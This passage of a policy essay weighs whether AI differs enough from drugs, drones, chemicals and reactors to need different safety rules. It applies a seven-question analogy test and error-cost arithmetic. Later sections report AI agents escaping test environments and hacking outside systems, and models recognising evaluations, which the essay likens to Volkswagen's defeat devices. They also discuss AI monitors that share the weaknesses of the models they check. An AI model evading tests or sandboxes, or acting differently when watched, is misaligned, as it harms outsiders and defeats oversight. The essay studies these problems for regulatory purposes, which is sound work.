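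He could be right about both the number of applications and the safety of the drugs, but these two reasons for speeding up drug review support different remedies. A large number of applications justifies hiring reviewers as much as it justifies dropping tests. His expectation of safer drugs is a forecast about a technology he sells, and clinical trials are the way to check it.

Amodei largely accepts this, since he would let a simulation replace an existing test only once the simulation works. He also notes that drugs with larger effects need smaller trials, so some time could be saved without new rules. He is less consistent when he asks agencies not to show "excessive skepticism" towards drugs that seem to work very well, because his plan for AI models would not let a developer's confidence replace a test.

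Anthropic's position on AI rules has also changed. In July 2024 it asked California's legislature to greatly narrow the state's power to act before a model had caused harm, and in 2026 Amodei wanted the federal government to be able to block a model's release. He says the risks have become clear since 2024, and cites Mythos's hacking skills. Outsiders can examine that reason, although much of the early evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic.

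### Is asking for regulation a form of capture?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The economic argument behind the charge is sound, because compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers and test engineers, which a large firm can spread over more sales. In *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, Mangu-Ward (2024) warns that a few companies with billions invested and a huge head start would benefit from rules they helped write. She also quotes Altman calling such concerns "intellectually dishonest", which does not answer them. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's framework to a tollbooth for start-ups that reach the frontier. Whether they would protect today's leaders depends on where the threshold lies and who pays, which the framework does not settle.

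Accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist with investments in technology companies, some of which would face lower costs under lighter rules. Capture also does not fully explain Anthropic's requests. A power to block releases would first restrain the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, and the company has supported exemptions for small developers. Neither point rules out self-interest, because a rule that restrains a large firm can still do more harm to its closest rivals. But an advantage for large firms does not prove capture, since Carpenter and Ting found that large firms tend to do better even under an unbiased regulator.

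Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Sacks, by contrast, fears that incumbents will win too much regulation.

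Experts mentioned agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss) in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. OpenAI's narrow definition of safety could be an example of agenda-setting, though a company that sincerely thought catastrophes mattered most would write the same definition. The study collected informed opinions from a small group. It can help investigators decide where to look, but it doesn't measure how far companies have changed any law.

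Lobbying records have a similar limit. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted about 3,400 people lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, more than twice as many as the year before. Such counts show how much effort companies and other groups put into lobbying, but not what they ask for or whether they get it.

Political donations are better evidence of what the donors want, and donors in the AI industry have funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier model safety. Seven months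 later, OpenAI praised the act in its federal framework as part of an emerging consensus that Congress should adopt. But Brockman had given his own money, not the company's. New York had also softened the act before it became law, so OpenAI may have been praising a version it found easier to accept.

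## What test should a claim of difference have to pass?

A company's motives and contradictions are reasons to check its claim of difference, but they can't show whether the claim is true. That requires comparing the products, and it's easy to compare them badly. Anyone can list twenty ways a drone differs from an airliner and twenty ways they are alike. Neither list shows whether drone operators should need pilots' licences until somebody explains which items are relevant to that question.

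### What makes a comparison hold

In an argument by analogy, someone takes two things known to be alike in some respects and infers that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who suggested in 1785 that other planets might have living creatures because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and some have moons.

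In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments as a table with a column for each thing. Some rows list properties that both things share, some list properties that only one has, and some list properties of the first that the second may or may not have. John Maynard Keynes had earlier called these the positive, negative and neutral analogy. The rows show how the two things are alike or different, and the columns show how each thing's properties are connected. Hesse required those connections to be causal. Reid had many likenesses but knew very little about how any of them affected life.

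Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because some similarities weaken the conclusion. For example, one could argue that simple life might exist on Mars because Mars is frozen, like the Antarctic lakes where microbes live. But the shared cold weakens that conclusion, because cold makes life harder. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica but a better place for life.

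Hesse also held that an analogy fails if the second thing lacks an essential property of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what is essential depends on what someone is trying to infer, and one of its legal examples illustrates this. In 1932 the House of Lords ruled that a ginger beer maker owed a duty of care to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The customer had no chance to examine the drink first. Judges later applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift fall, but not to the supplier of a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine it and knew about the defects. The outcome depended on whether the victim could have found the fault, not on how closely a lift or a crane resembles a bottle of ginger beer.

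Paul Bartha centred his 2010 account on this kind of relevance. He requires a clear connection, in the first case, between the shared features and the feature someone wants to infer. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the second case, so the second case must not be known to lack any feature the connection relies on.

For safety rules, the first case is a product that governments already regulate, and the inference is that some component of its safety regime would also reduce harm from a new product. Bartha's connection is then the way that component works. Drug trials, for example, work partly because every pill contains the same molecule. A new product could differ from a pill in many other ways without making trials less effective, but trials would work less well for a product that kept changing.

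A difference between AI and another industry defeats a comparison only if it breaks the way a component of that industry's safety rules reduces harm, and no adjustment to the component would repair it. The second condition is needed because regulators can change their rules. Philosophers of analogy can do without it, since nobody can change Mars to make an inference about it hold.

Claims of sameness have to meet the same standard. Someone who wants drug-style approval for a new product should explain why approval works for drugs and show that the same reasons apply to the new product. The fact that both can kill people is only a reason to investigate the idea.

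The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can sort good analogies from bad ones, because each depends on facts about its own subject. His doubt applies here too, since only someone who knows about reactors can say whether a difference stops a reactor rule from working for AI. A list of questions can still help people find the relevant facts. Archaeologists, among others, use such lists to judge their analogies.

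### Seven questions

The test below combines older ideas in a new way. The requirement of a relevant connection comes from Bartha, the requirement of a substitute from the FAA's treatment of unusual aircraft, and the idea of checking conditions one by one from Carpenter and Ezell's work on drug approval. Several other points come from *Structuring Techlaw*, by the legal scholars Crootof and Ard (2021).

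1. Which component does the claim concern? A firm may object to a licence, an inspection or a whole safety regime. If it objects to the whole regime, it has to answer the remaining questions for each component.

2. How does that component reduce harm? Crootof and Ard point out that having four wheels makes a car like a wagon under a law about axles, but is irrelevant under a law about speed. Some protections are also accidental. *Technology Law* (2025), a textbook that Crootof co-writes, considers cars that could drive themselves back to the lender after a missed payment. The law on repossession aims to keep the public safe, but the need to send a person also gave borrowers some human contact, which no statute had to guarantee.

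3. Which condition does the difference remove, and what is the evidence? Treaties of the 1930s required submarines, like surface warships, to make sure that a merchant ship's passengers and crew were safe before sinking it. That assumed the attacker could take people on board, and a submarine had no room. Anyone could check this by looking inside one. Most claims need more evidence, such as test results or operating records, and people outside the company should be able to examine it.

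4. Do other regulated products share the feature? If they do, and the component works for them, the feature can't be what defeats it. Banks change their products constantly, for example, and examiners still supervise them. It is worth confirming that the component does work elsewhere, because the same rule can fail in two industries.

5. What substitute would serve the same aim? Sailors drown whether a submarine or a battleship sinks their ship. The submarine's size was a good objection to one way of protecting them, but it didn't make them less worth protecting.

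6. Does the difference call for less protection or more? A lighter aircraft does less damage when it falls, while a battery that can catch fire by itself needs extra safeguards. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers* (1983) found that American law tended to screen new risks before anyone could take them and to set standards for old ones, even where one agency handled both. Being new has therefore often meant stricter control. That habit can be a mistake too, if it keeps an older and more dangerous product in use.

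7. Who bears the risk meanwhile, and when will somebody review the decision? Calling for a full study first doesn't avoid the choice, as Crootof and Ard note, because some rule has to apply until the study is finished. Leaving a product alone in the meantime can last a long time. Doctors knew about the dangers of leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the industry fought off regulation for more than 50 years.

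A claim may succeed for one component and fail for another. Even a successful claim will often lead to a changed rule rather than an exemption, because the danger usually remains. Exempting the product without a substitute makes sense if the component does nothing useful for it, or too little to justify the burden of complying.

### Drones and derivatives

It is fairer to judge old claims using only the evidence people had by a chosen date, because such claims are easy to judge once we know how they turned out.

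When the FAA published its rule for small drones in June 2016, the components at issue were the airworthiness certificate and the cockpit pilot's licence. The certificate protects people on board and people below, but a drone carries no one, and a light drone threatens people below much less than an airliner does. The licence tests skills for flying from a cockpit, which a drone operator doesn't do. The evidence for these differences was the FAA's training requirements and the flights it had already exempted. Model aircraft shared the relevant features.

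The new operating limits and the simpler operator's certificate also served as substitutes. The differences justified less protection against crashes caused by poor construction, and more against lost radio links and unseen aircraft. The people most at risk were on the ground and had not agreed to the risk, so there was good reason to keep drones from flying over them while the FAA gathered evidence. The claim passes for both certificates, but only for flights like those the FAA had already allowed. Pirker's broader claim fails, because the ban on reckless flying works the same way wherever the pilot is sitting.

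In November 1999, the heads of four agencies recommended an exclusion for privately traded derivatives, which Congress later adopted. Their two main reasons were that the buyers were experts and that the contracts were hard to manipulate. These were good objections to rules meant to protect naive customers and stop traders from cornering markets.

But Born had also asked about capital and clearing, which limit the damage from a dealer's losses however expert its customers are. Banks that lend to experts still have to hold capital. The proposed substitute was for each party to monitor the other's finances. The near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management had tested that arrangement 14 months earlier, and even its expert creditors had needed official help to organise a rescue. If such a rescue failed, people outside the contracts could lose money. The market had also been growing so fast that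 any exclusion needed an early review.

On the evidence available in 1999, the claim passes the test for rules that protect customers but is doubtful at best for rules on capital and clearing. The test might not have changed any official's mind. The creditors had paid for the rescue themselves, and an optimist could take that as proof that private firms could deal with their own failures. But the officials would have had to argue that point, which they did not address in their remarks about expert buyers.

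These two results are weak support for the test, because cases like these helped to shape it. The interest in separate components came largely from drones, and the concern for outsiders came largely from derivatives. A better trial would be to write down the test's answers for a dispute that is still open, such as the one over drone flights beyond the operator's sight, and check them in ten years.

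### What to do when the answer is doubtful

Regulators often have to decide before the evidence is good enough. Competition lawyers use the error-cost framework for such decisions. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Error Costs* describes the framework's aim as minimising the costs of stopping good conduct, permitting bad conduct, and running the system.

The same reasoning works for exemptions. Let p be the chance that a rule does not fit the new product, C the cost of applying a misfitting rule, and H the harm that a fitting rule would prevent. A regulator who keeps the rule makes a mistake only if it does not fit, so the expected loss is pC. A regulator who grants an exemption makes a mistake only if the rule does fit, so the expected loss is (1 − p)H. On this reasoning, a regulator should exempt the product only if

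pC > (1 − p)H,

which is the same as requiring p to be greater than H/(C + H). The regulator's cutoff for approving a drug in Henry and Ottaviani's model has the same form.

Suppose shipyards build ferries with a new kind of hull and ask for an exemption from yearly inspections. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the inspections are useless for these hulls, they waste $40 million a year, mostly because the ferries are out of service. If the inspections work, they prevent accidents that would cost $160 million a year. The regulator should grant the exemption only if the chance that the inspections are useless is above 160/200, or 80%. At 60%, it should keep them, because the expected loss is $24 million a year with inspections and $64 million without. If the two costs were swapped, the cutoff would be 20%.

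Now add a lighter inspection, which costs $10 million a year whether or not the hulls need it and prevents nine-tenths of the accident costs. The expected yearly losses, in millions of dollars, are:

| Chance that the full inspection does not fit | Keep it | Use the lighter inspection | Exempt the ferries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 | 21.2 | 112 |
| 60% | 24 | 16.4 | 64 |
| 90% | 36 | 11.6 | 16 |
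| 95% | 38 | 10.8 | 8 |

The lighter inspection is the best choice when the chance of a misfit is between about 46% and 93%. Without that option, a full exemption would be the best choice above 80% instead of 93%, so considering only the old rule or no rule can make exemption look better than it is. These calculations leave out the ordinary cost of an inspection that works, and including it would favour the lighter options somewhat. They also assume that the hulls are safe if the full inspection does not fit. If the hulls have another weakness that a different check could find, adjusting the rule becomes more attractive.

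Nobody will know p precisely, but a regulator can work backwards to calculate how confident the shipyards would have to be, then ask whether their evidence justifies that much confidence.

The result also depends on how long each mistake lasts. In *Antitrust Error Costs*, Hovenkamp describes Frank Easterbrook's 1984 argument that markets correct monopolies fairly quickly while courts' errors tend to persist, so wrongly condemning a company does more damage than wrongly letting it off. Suppose a needless inspection rule lasts ten years, while officials notice and reverse a bad exemption after one. The rule then costs $400 million in total and the exemption $160 million, so the original 80% cutoff falls to 29%. Hovenkamp thinks Easterbrook used this idea to rationalise a bias against enforcement. The formula can't settle that, because how long mistakes last is a factual question whose answer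 varies between industries, and some harms, such as passengers drowning, can't be reversed even when the mistake is corrected.

Irreversible harm has to count for all the years it lasts. If a rule removes a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, H is $1 billion a year. With C still at $40 million, the cutoff is about 96%. H includes only the harm that this particular rule prevents, so a disaster the rule does nothing about adds nothing to H, however terrible it would be. Otherwise, a big enough disaster would seem to justify almost any rule.

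Keeping a rule can do irreversible harm too. Crootof and Ard note that more testing of a cancer treatment may prevent deadly side effects while other patients die waiting for it. If only one of the two mistakes is permanent, it makes sense to risk the other while learning more, but with medicines both can be permanent. Waiting to regulate can also close off choices, because people who have already bought insecure household devices are unwilling to pay for new ones.

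The formula also adds together losses that fall on different people. The shipyards and their customers would gain from an exemption, while passengers and crew would bear most of the danger. Two exemptions with the same total could differ greatly in fairness, and the formula can't show that difference, whatever values are used for p, C and H.

### Rival approaches

Crootof and Ard think it is a mistake to begin by asking whether a technology is exceptional. They begin with three kinds of legal uncertainty: whether an existing law applies, whether it still achieves its purpose, and which institution has the authority, skill and legitimacy to decide. Lawmakers should then choose between a permissive and a precautionary approach, and only after that decide whether to extend the old law, write a new one or rebuild the system. *Technology Law* leaves out the question "What is new?" because most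 new technologies cause no legal trouble (speed limits clearly apply to the latest Honda Civic), and old ones can cause it as their uses change.

This method has an advantage over the seven questions because it covers who should run a rule. An agency may lack the staff or public trust to carry out even a well-designed test. But the three kinds of uncertainty don't establish how large a difference has to be before a regulator should set aside an old rule.

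Both methods are hard to apply when people disagree about what a rule is for. In 1916 an American court held that a law about seizing wagons used to carry liquor into prohibited areas did not cover automobiles. A judge who thought the law's purpose was to punish the delivery of liquor could have decided the opposite. Asking how a component reduces harm exposes such disagreements, but politicians or judges still have to resolve them.

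Jones (2017) raises a more basic objection in *Does Technology Drive Law*. She argues that a technology's own qualities don't force the law to change, because the law responds to the same technology differently in different places. Three American states put a hold on drones while their legislatures considered them. Britain covered drones with cameras under its data protection law and its code for security cameras, and Germany relied on its existing rule that publishing someone's picture requires consent. The United States granted a patent on a mouse engineered to develop cancer, while Canada's Supreme Court refused one under a patent law with almost identical wording. Jones concludes that no technology has ever been so exceptional that it forced the law to change, and that lawyers and officials construct the idea that a technology is new.

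Her examples are good evidence that nobody can work out the right law from a machine's specifications alone, but weaker evidence against claims about a single component. The differences she finds over drones concern privacy, on which the countries already had very different laws. She notes that European countries, like the United States, limited the size of drones and where they could fly, and had licensing and insurance schemes. A falling drone does as much damage in one country as in another, so it is not surprising that the safety rules were more alike. Her method is still useful for checking a claim. If another country has managed the same product under its ordinary law, the problem may be a gap in local law that the product has merely exposed.

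In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers should leave most new technology to judges, who would adapt old doctrines case by case. He wants lawmakers to rely on general principles, accept how little they can know in advance, and allow innovation until it demonstrably causes harm. He grants that new technology sometimes requires legal change, but wants such changes to be rare, modest and general.

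The case for general law is persuasive where the old principle doesn't depend on the technology. Chatbots sometimes make false and damaging statements about real people. Dickinson argues that defamation law doesn't need rewriting to cover these statements, because it has never required a human author. A telephone company was once liable for a directory that changed a repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear". Defamation law makes publishers liable for carelessness or for continuing to publish something they know is false. A company that runs a chatbot can do either, so Dickinson's claim of sameness passes the test.

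He also gives a good example of a law that outlived its purpose. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, and ten years later extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. Some of its wording could then make it a crime for an employee to check personal email against company policy. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021. This supports his warning about writing rules for a particular technology, but it also shows how slowly courts can correct a mistake. A fixed review date might have led to a correction sooner.

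Dickinson borrows another argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among millions of people and that no central authority could collect it. This is a strong reason for officials not to decide how much convenience people should give up for a little more safety, but a weaker reason not to require tests. Whether a battery catches fire when it overheats doesn't depend on people's preferences, and a company may never find out unless someone makes it test the battery.

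Dickinson also disagrees with Crootof and Ard about what follows from a theory of politics they all use, which predicts that small groups with a lot at stake will organise better than a large public with a little at stake each. Dickinson infers that big technology companies will shape new rules to suit themselves. Crootof and Ard infer that caution is easier to correct than permissiveness, because a company held back by a needless rule will fight it, while scattered victims of a harmful product often can't fight back. Both can be right about different rules. A needless rule that hurts the largest firms will probably meet organised opposition, but one that hurts only start-ups may last for decades, with the largest firms defending it.

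Relying on courts has a more serious weakness when the harm is very large. Courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and Dickinson admits that tracing the fault may be impossible when, say, a self-driving car swerves to avoid something that isn't there. He suggests remedies from existing law, such as making the company pay without proof of fault, or presuming it was careless unless it shows otherwise. These could work well for car crashes, but they would do little if the damage exceeded everything the company owned. American steamboat owners were often too poor to be worth suing, even over much smaller disasters.

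Governments can use both courts and regulators. *Activity-Generating Regulation* uses a mathematical model to compare lawsuits alone, regulation alone and the two together. In one of its examples, a regulator sorts power plant designs into safe and less safe, and requires extra precautions only for the less safe ones. Regulation of this kind can encourage useful activity as well as restrain it, because without it a company that fears ruinous lawsuits may decide not to build the plant.

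## Which of AI's claimed differences are real, and what do they change?

Most of the differences people cite between AI and other products are real. Developers replace models quickly, and nobody can list everything a model might do. But vaccines, chemicals and household wiring share some of these features, and regulators have found ways to handle them. For each difference, readers can use the seven-question test to judge whether an adjusted rule could still reduce harm.

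### Short product lives

Fast Company's *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug* notes that Anthropic once released two major versions of Claude within ten weeks. It argues that a better model would replace the one under review before a drug-style review could finish. That would clearly be true if the review took as long as a drug's clinical trials.

Makers of flu vaccines also replace their product every year. The virus keeps changing, so each February the World Health Organization recommends which strains the vaccine for the next northern winter should cover, and the FDA chooses the strains for American vaccines soon afterwards. Manufacturers then have about six months to produce the doses. They file a supplement for the new strains, make the vaccine by the process the FDA has already approved, and send the agency samples and test results from their batches. They don't repeat the large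 trials they ran to get their licence.

The drawback is that nobody knows how well a season's vaccine works until millions of people have had it. American estimates of its effectiveness range from 19% in 2014–15 to 60% in 2010–11.

A regulator could handle successive AI models in a similar way, by approving a developer's methods once and then testing what had changed. But while a vaccine's makers know how this year's version differs from last year's, a new AI model may have skills its developer didn't intend. Each model would need its own test for dangerous skills, and the test would have to be quick. The 30 days that the American order of June 2026 gives the government would take up 7 to 10% of a model's 10 to 15 months on the market.

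Delay may also do less harm than the comparison with medicines suggests. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy. But customers can keep using the old model during the review, so they lose only the improvement, and only until the review ends. A patient with no other treatment loses all the benefit the new drug could have provided. A small improvement for a huge number of users still adds up, which is a good reason to keep reviews short.

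Short product lives rule out trials that last for years. They don't rule out brief tests or bank-style supervision of the developer.

### Countless uses

An industrial solvent may end up in paint, glue, dry cleaning and electronics, and its maker can't predict every use. An American company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand. Officials consider the chemical's toxicity, its intended uses, and other uses they can reasonably foresee. They can then require another notice before anyone starts a significant new use.

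This system has often worked badly. Congress created it in 1976 and let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without review. The EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome alternatives. A regulator that has to justify every restriction on a general-purpose product in that much detail may achieve very little.

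Electrical safety rules mostly address dangers, regardless of what customers use the electricity for. Laboratories check whether equipment could give someone a shock or start a fire, and American employers must generally use equipment that a recognised laboratory has certified. Some tests of AI models similarly cover a few named dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The electrical comparison fails for misuse, because a socket is dangerous when it is faulty, but a model that works perfectly can help a criminal. Chemical rules deal with this problem too. Ammonium nitrate is both a fertiliser and a bomb ingredient, so since 2021 the European Union has barred shops from selling the concentrated form to the general public, while farmers can still buy it. Anthropic similarly limited Mythos to people who defend computer networks.

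Drug approval includes weighing a drug's overall benefits against its risks. A regulator could not do this for general-purpose AI models because they have so many uses, and would have to set limits on particular dangers instead.

### Unexplained workings

The FDA approved lithium to treat mania in 1970, and its US label still lists its mechanism as unknown. Doctors manage by monitoring its effects. The helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, so they regularly measure its level in patients' blood.

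AI developers can also watch what a model does, but results carry over less reliably from one case to the next than in medicine, where one patient's liver works much like another's. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time. A model that passes a test may therefore fail when the same request is worded differently.

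Levy and Perl propose a way to certify AI without looking inside it. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it covers. Testers then take an input that the system handles correctly and make many small random changes to it. Each time, they record the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after rescaling, the testers can calculate how often a change would cause an error, even if none did during the test. They repeat this for many inputs and average the results, with a margin of error.

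The estimates came within 1% of the exact answer on networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for researchers to work that answer out. Frontier models are much larger, and the scores don't always follow a bell curve. Levy and Perl's example is language models reading text with random typing errors. The method also covers only accidental failures, not deliberate attacks. It therefore suits the automatic braking system in their case study better than a chatbot whose users are trying to trick it.

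The lack of an explanation is therefore a problem for testing what a model does, as well as for aircraft-style evidence. Such testing is still possible, but it proves less than a drug trial does.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A company can ask pharmacies to return a contaminated drug, but once somebody publishes a model's weights, Fast Company points out, people can copy them exactly, at almost no cost, and send them across borders. This difference is real, but it doesn't apply to every model. When a developer keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access, it can recall the model faster than any drug company could recall a drug, by withdrawing it from all its customers at once, as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026.

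Even if a developer withdraws a model, other models trained on its answers may still have some of its abilities. Training a model this way is called distillation. According to Fast Company, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and were using the answers to train their own models.

Living things may be the closest comparison. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and are still spreading. Many governments now require a permit before anyone releases a foreign insect to control a pest, and researchers first test in quarantine what else it will eat. Mistakes still happen. From the late 1960s, officials in North America released a European weevil to control weedy thistles, and it also attacked native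 ones.

When nobody can undo a release, checking the product beforehand becomes more valuable. Fast Company treats the lack of a recall as a reason why drug-style rules don't suit AI, but that reasoning holds only for rules about recall, not for checks before release. Publishing a model's weights could require stricter evidence than selling access to it, because a developer can withdraw access but not published weights.

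Being unable to recall a model does weaken enforcement, because a national regulator can't stop a foreign laboratory from publishing weights or its own citizens from downloading them. Fast Company goes further, saying regulators would have to track potentially anyone with a laptop. That fairly describes who could adapt a published model, but far fewer organisations have the data centres to train a frontier model.

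### Tests that a model can recognise

The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee and can often tell that they may be under test. Recognising a test does no harm if a model behaves the same way regardless. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has published little about how far recognising a test changes the behaviour of its latest Mythos model.

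Volkswagen sold cars that behaved differently under test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during an official test. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

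Laboratory tests missed Volkswagen's defeat device software for years. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by testing cars on the road (Ferrara, 2026, *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*). The EPA accused Volkswagen in September 2015, and a week later told all carmakers that it would screen for such software. *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported that the agency would no longer rely on laboratory tests alone. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth billions.

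The EPA kept its laboratory test and added checks that manufacturers would find harder to predict. AI regulators could similarly keep some tests secret and watch how a model behaves in use. Secrecy is only a partial answer. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market for AI models and found that hiding the test questions made scores match users' satisfaction more closely on most tests but less closely on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to investigate because the companies and customers were simulated.

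Two things make the problem harder for AI than for cars. First, Volkswagen installed its software deliberately, and the threat of prosecution can deter other companies from doing the same. Ferrara argues that a model can acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and a fine can't deter a developer from something it doesn't know about. The law would have to require developers to look for it. Second, cars pollute on every trip, so a short drive with the right equipment exposes the fraud, whereas a model might behave dangerously so rarely that months of ordinary use wouldn't reveal it.

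Testing before release can find dangerous skills and careless mistakes. But good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour after release, so a safety regime that relied on it alone would be unsound.

### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the agent found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to escape the test environment, and reached the internet. At least one of the models behind the agent was unreleased.

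Claude models also broke into outsiders' systems during tests, in four incidents with a more ordinary cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. In a hacking test by AISI, a government institute, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

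A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would have come too late for most of these victims. Drug regulators face a similar problem. A drug's first trial in people can injure them, so the FDA must have a chance to object before the trial starts. But unlike Hugging Face, most of the people a drug trial endangers have agreed to take part.

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs are a better comparison. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms in Surrey, in southern England. Investigators traced the virus to a nearby site at Pirbright, where a government-funded institute and a vaccine company both worked with it. The site's drains had leaked. The farmers were not customers of either organisation. British law already required a licence to work with the virus and inspections of the site's containment. These rules failed to prevent the leak, and a review criticised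 the arrangement because the government department that licensed the site was also a major customer of the institute. Inspection then passed to the Health and Safety Executive, an independent safety regulator.

Similar rules for AI would cover a developer's internal containment, monitoring and incident reports, whether or not it meant to sell the model. Existing law may not cover all of this. The EU's AI Act exempts research, yet the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the plans said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies.

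Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers such incidents. If it does not, Europe has a gap in its law, which legislators could close by regulating development directly, as they already do for germs.

### Catastrophes too rare to count

Levy and Perl note that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours applies to systems such as flight control. Nobody uses test flights to check that a system meets this limit, because doing so with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or one aircraft flying continuously for more than 340,000 years.

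Engineers get around this by combining failure rates that they can measure. If each of two systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one cause can disable both. The Boeing 787's battery fires showed how badly an estimate can go wrong when it depends on a hidden assumption.

The same arithmetic applies to the safeguards around an AI model. Suppose two filters each miss one dangerous request in a thousand. If their failures were independent, together they would miss one in a million. But if an attacker finds a weakness that both filters share, the second adds almost nothing. This is a particular concern for companies that use one AI model to monitor another, because both may have learned from similar data.

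Nuclear regulators have used such calculations since the 1970s. The American benchmark is less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone wrecked five cores, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The designs and countries differed, so this doesn't refute any particular American estimate, but it is a reason to distrust very low estimates of risk.

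AI testers do have one advantage, which is that they can run a model millions of times. Three million trials without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in a million, provided the trials resembled real use. That is impressive for everyday mistakes, but it is little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that begins with a clever attacker, who will look for the requests that random testing missed.

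It can be easier to measure what a model is able to do than how often it would do it. If skilled testers with every advantage can't get a model to carry out a serious cyberattack, nobody needs to estimate how often it would. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and by the time of Mythos, Anthropic could no longer make it about hacking.

Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming that the worst disaster on record is the worst that could happen, a warning they take from the writer Nassim Taleb. They also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule whenever somebody can imagine the end of the world. A regulator can avoid both mistakes by requiring several independent safeguards without claiming to know the exact risk.

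Compensating victims would also be difficult, because a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. American reactor owners must carry insurance and contribute to an industry pool, which together provide about $16 billion, and Congress capped their liability at roughly that amount. A similar pool for AI would help victims of a moderate disaster but would do much less for victims of an engineered epidemic.

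Regulators can't base approval on a count of past harms when those harms are rare. Nuclear and aviation regulators show that a government can still refuse permission without such a count, provided engineers understand the machine well enough.

### Is a model's output protected speech?

The argument that licensing a model is a prior restraint on speech is about whether the licence would be constitutional in the United States, not whether it would work. A safety rule could save thousands of lives and still be unconstitutional there. The argument matters little in countries with different laws on speech.

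American courts allow some licences that affect expression. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to review films before anyone showed them, but only if the censor decided quickly, bore the burden of proof, and went to court to enforce a ban. An AI regulator that could delay an application for a year would have trouble meeting those conditions.

The cases on software are closer. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the rule was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rule before the rehearing.

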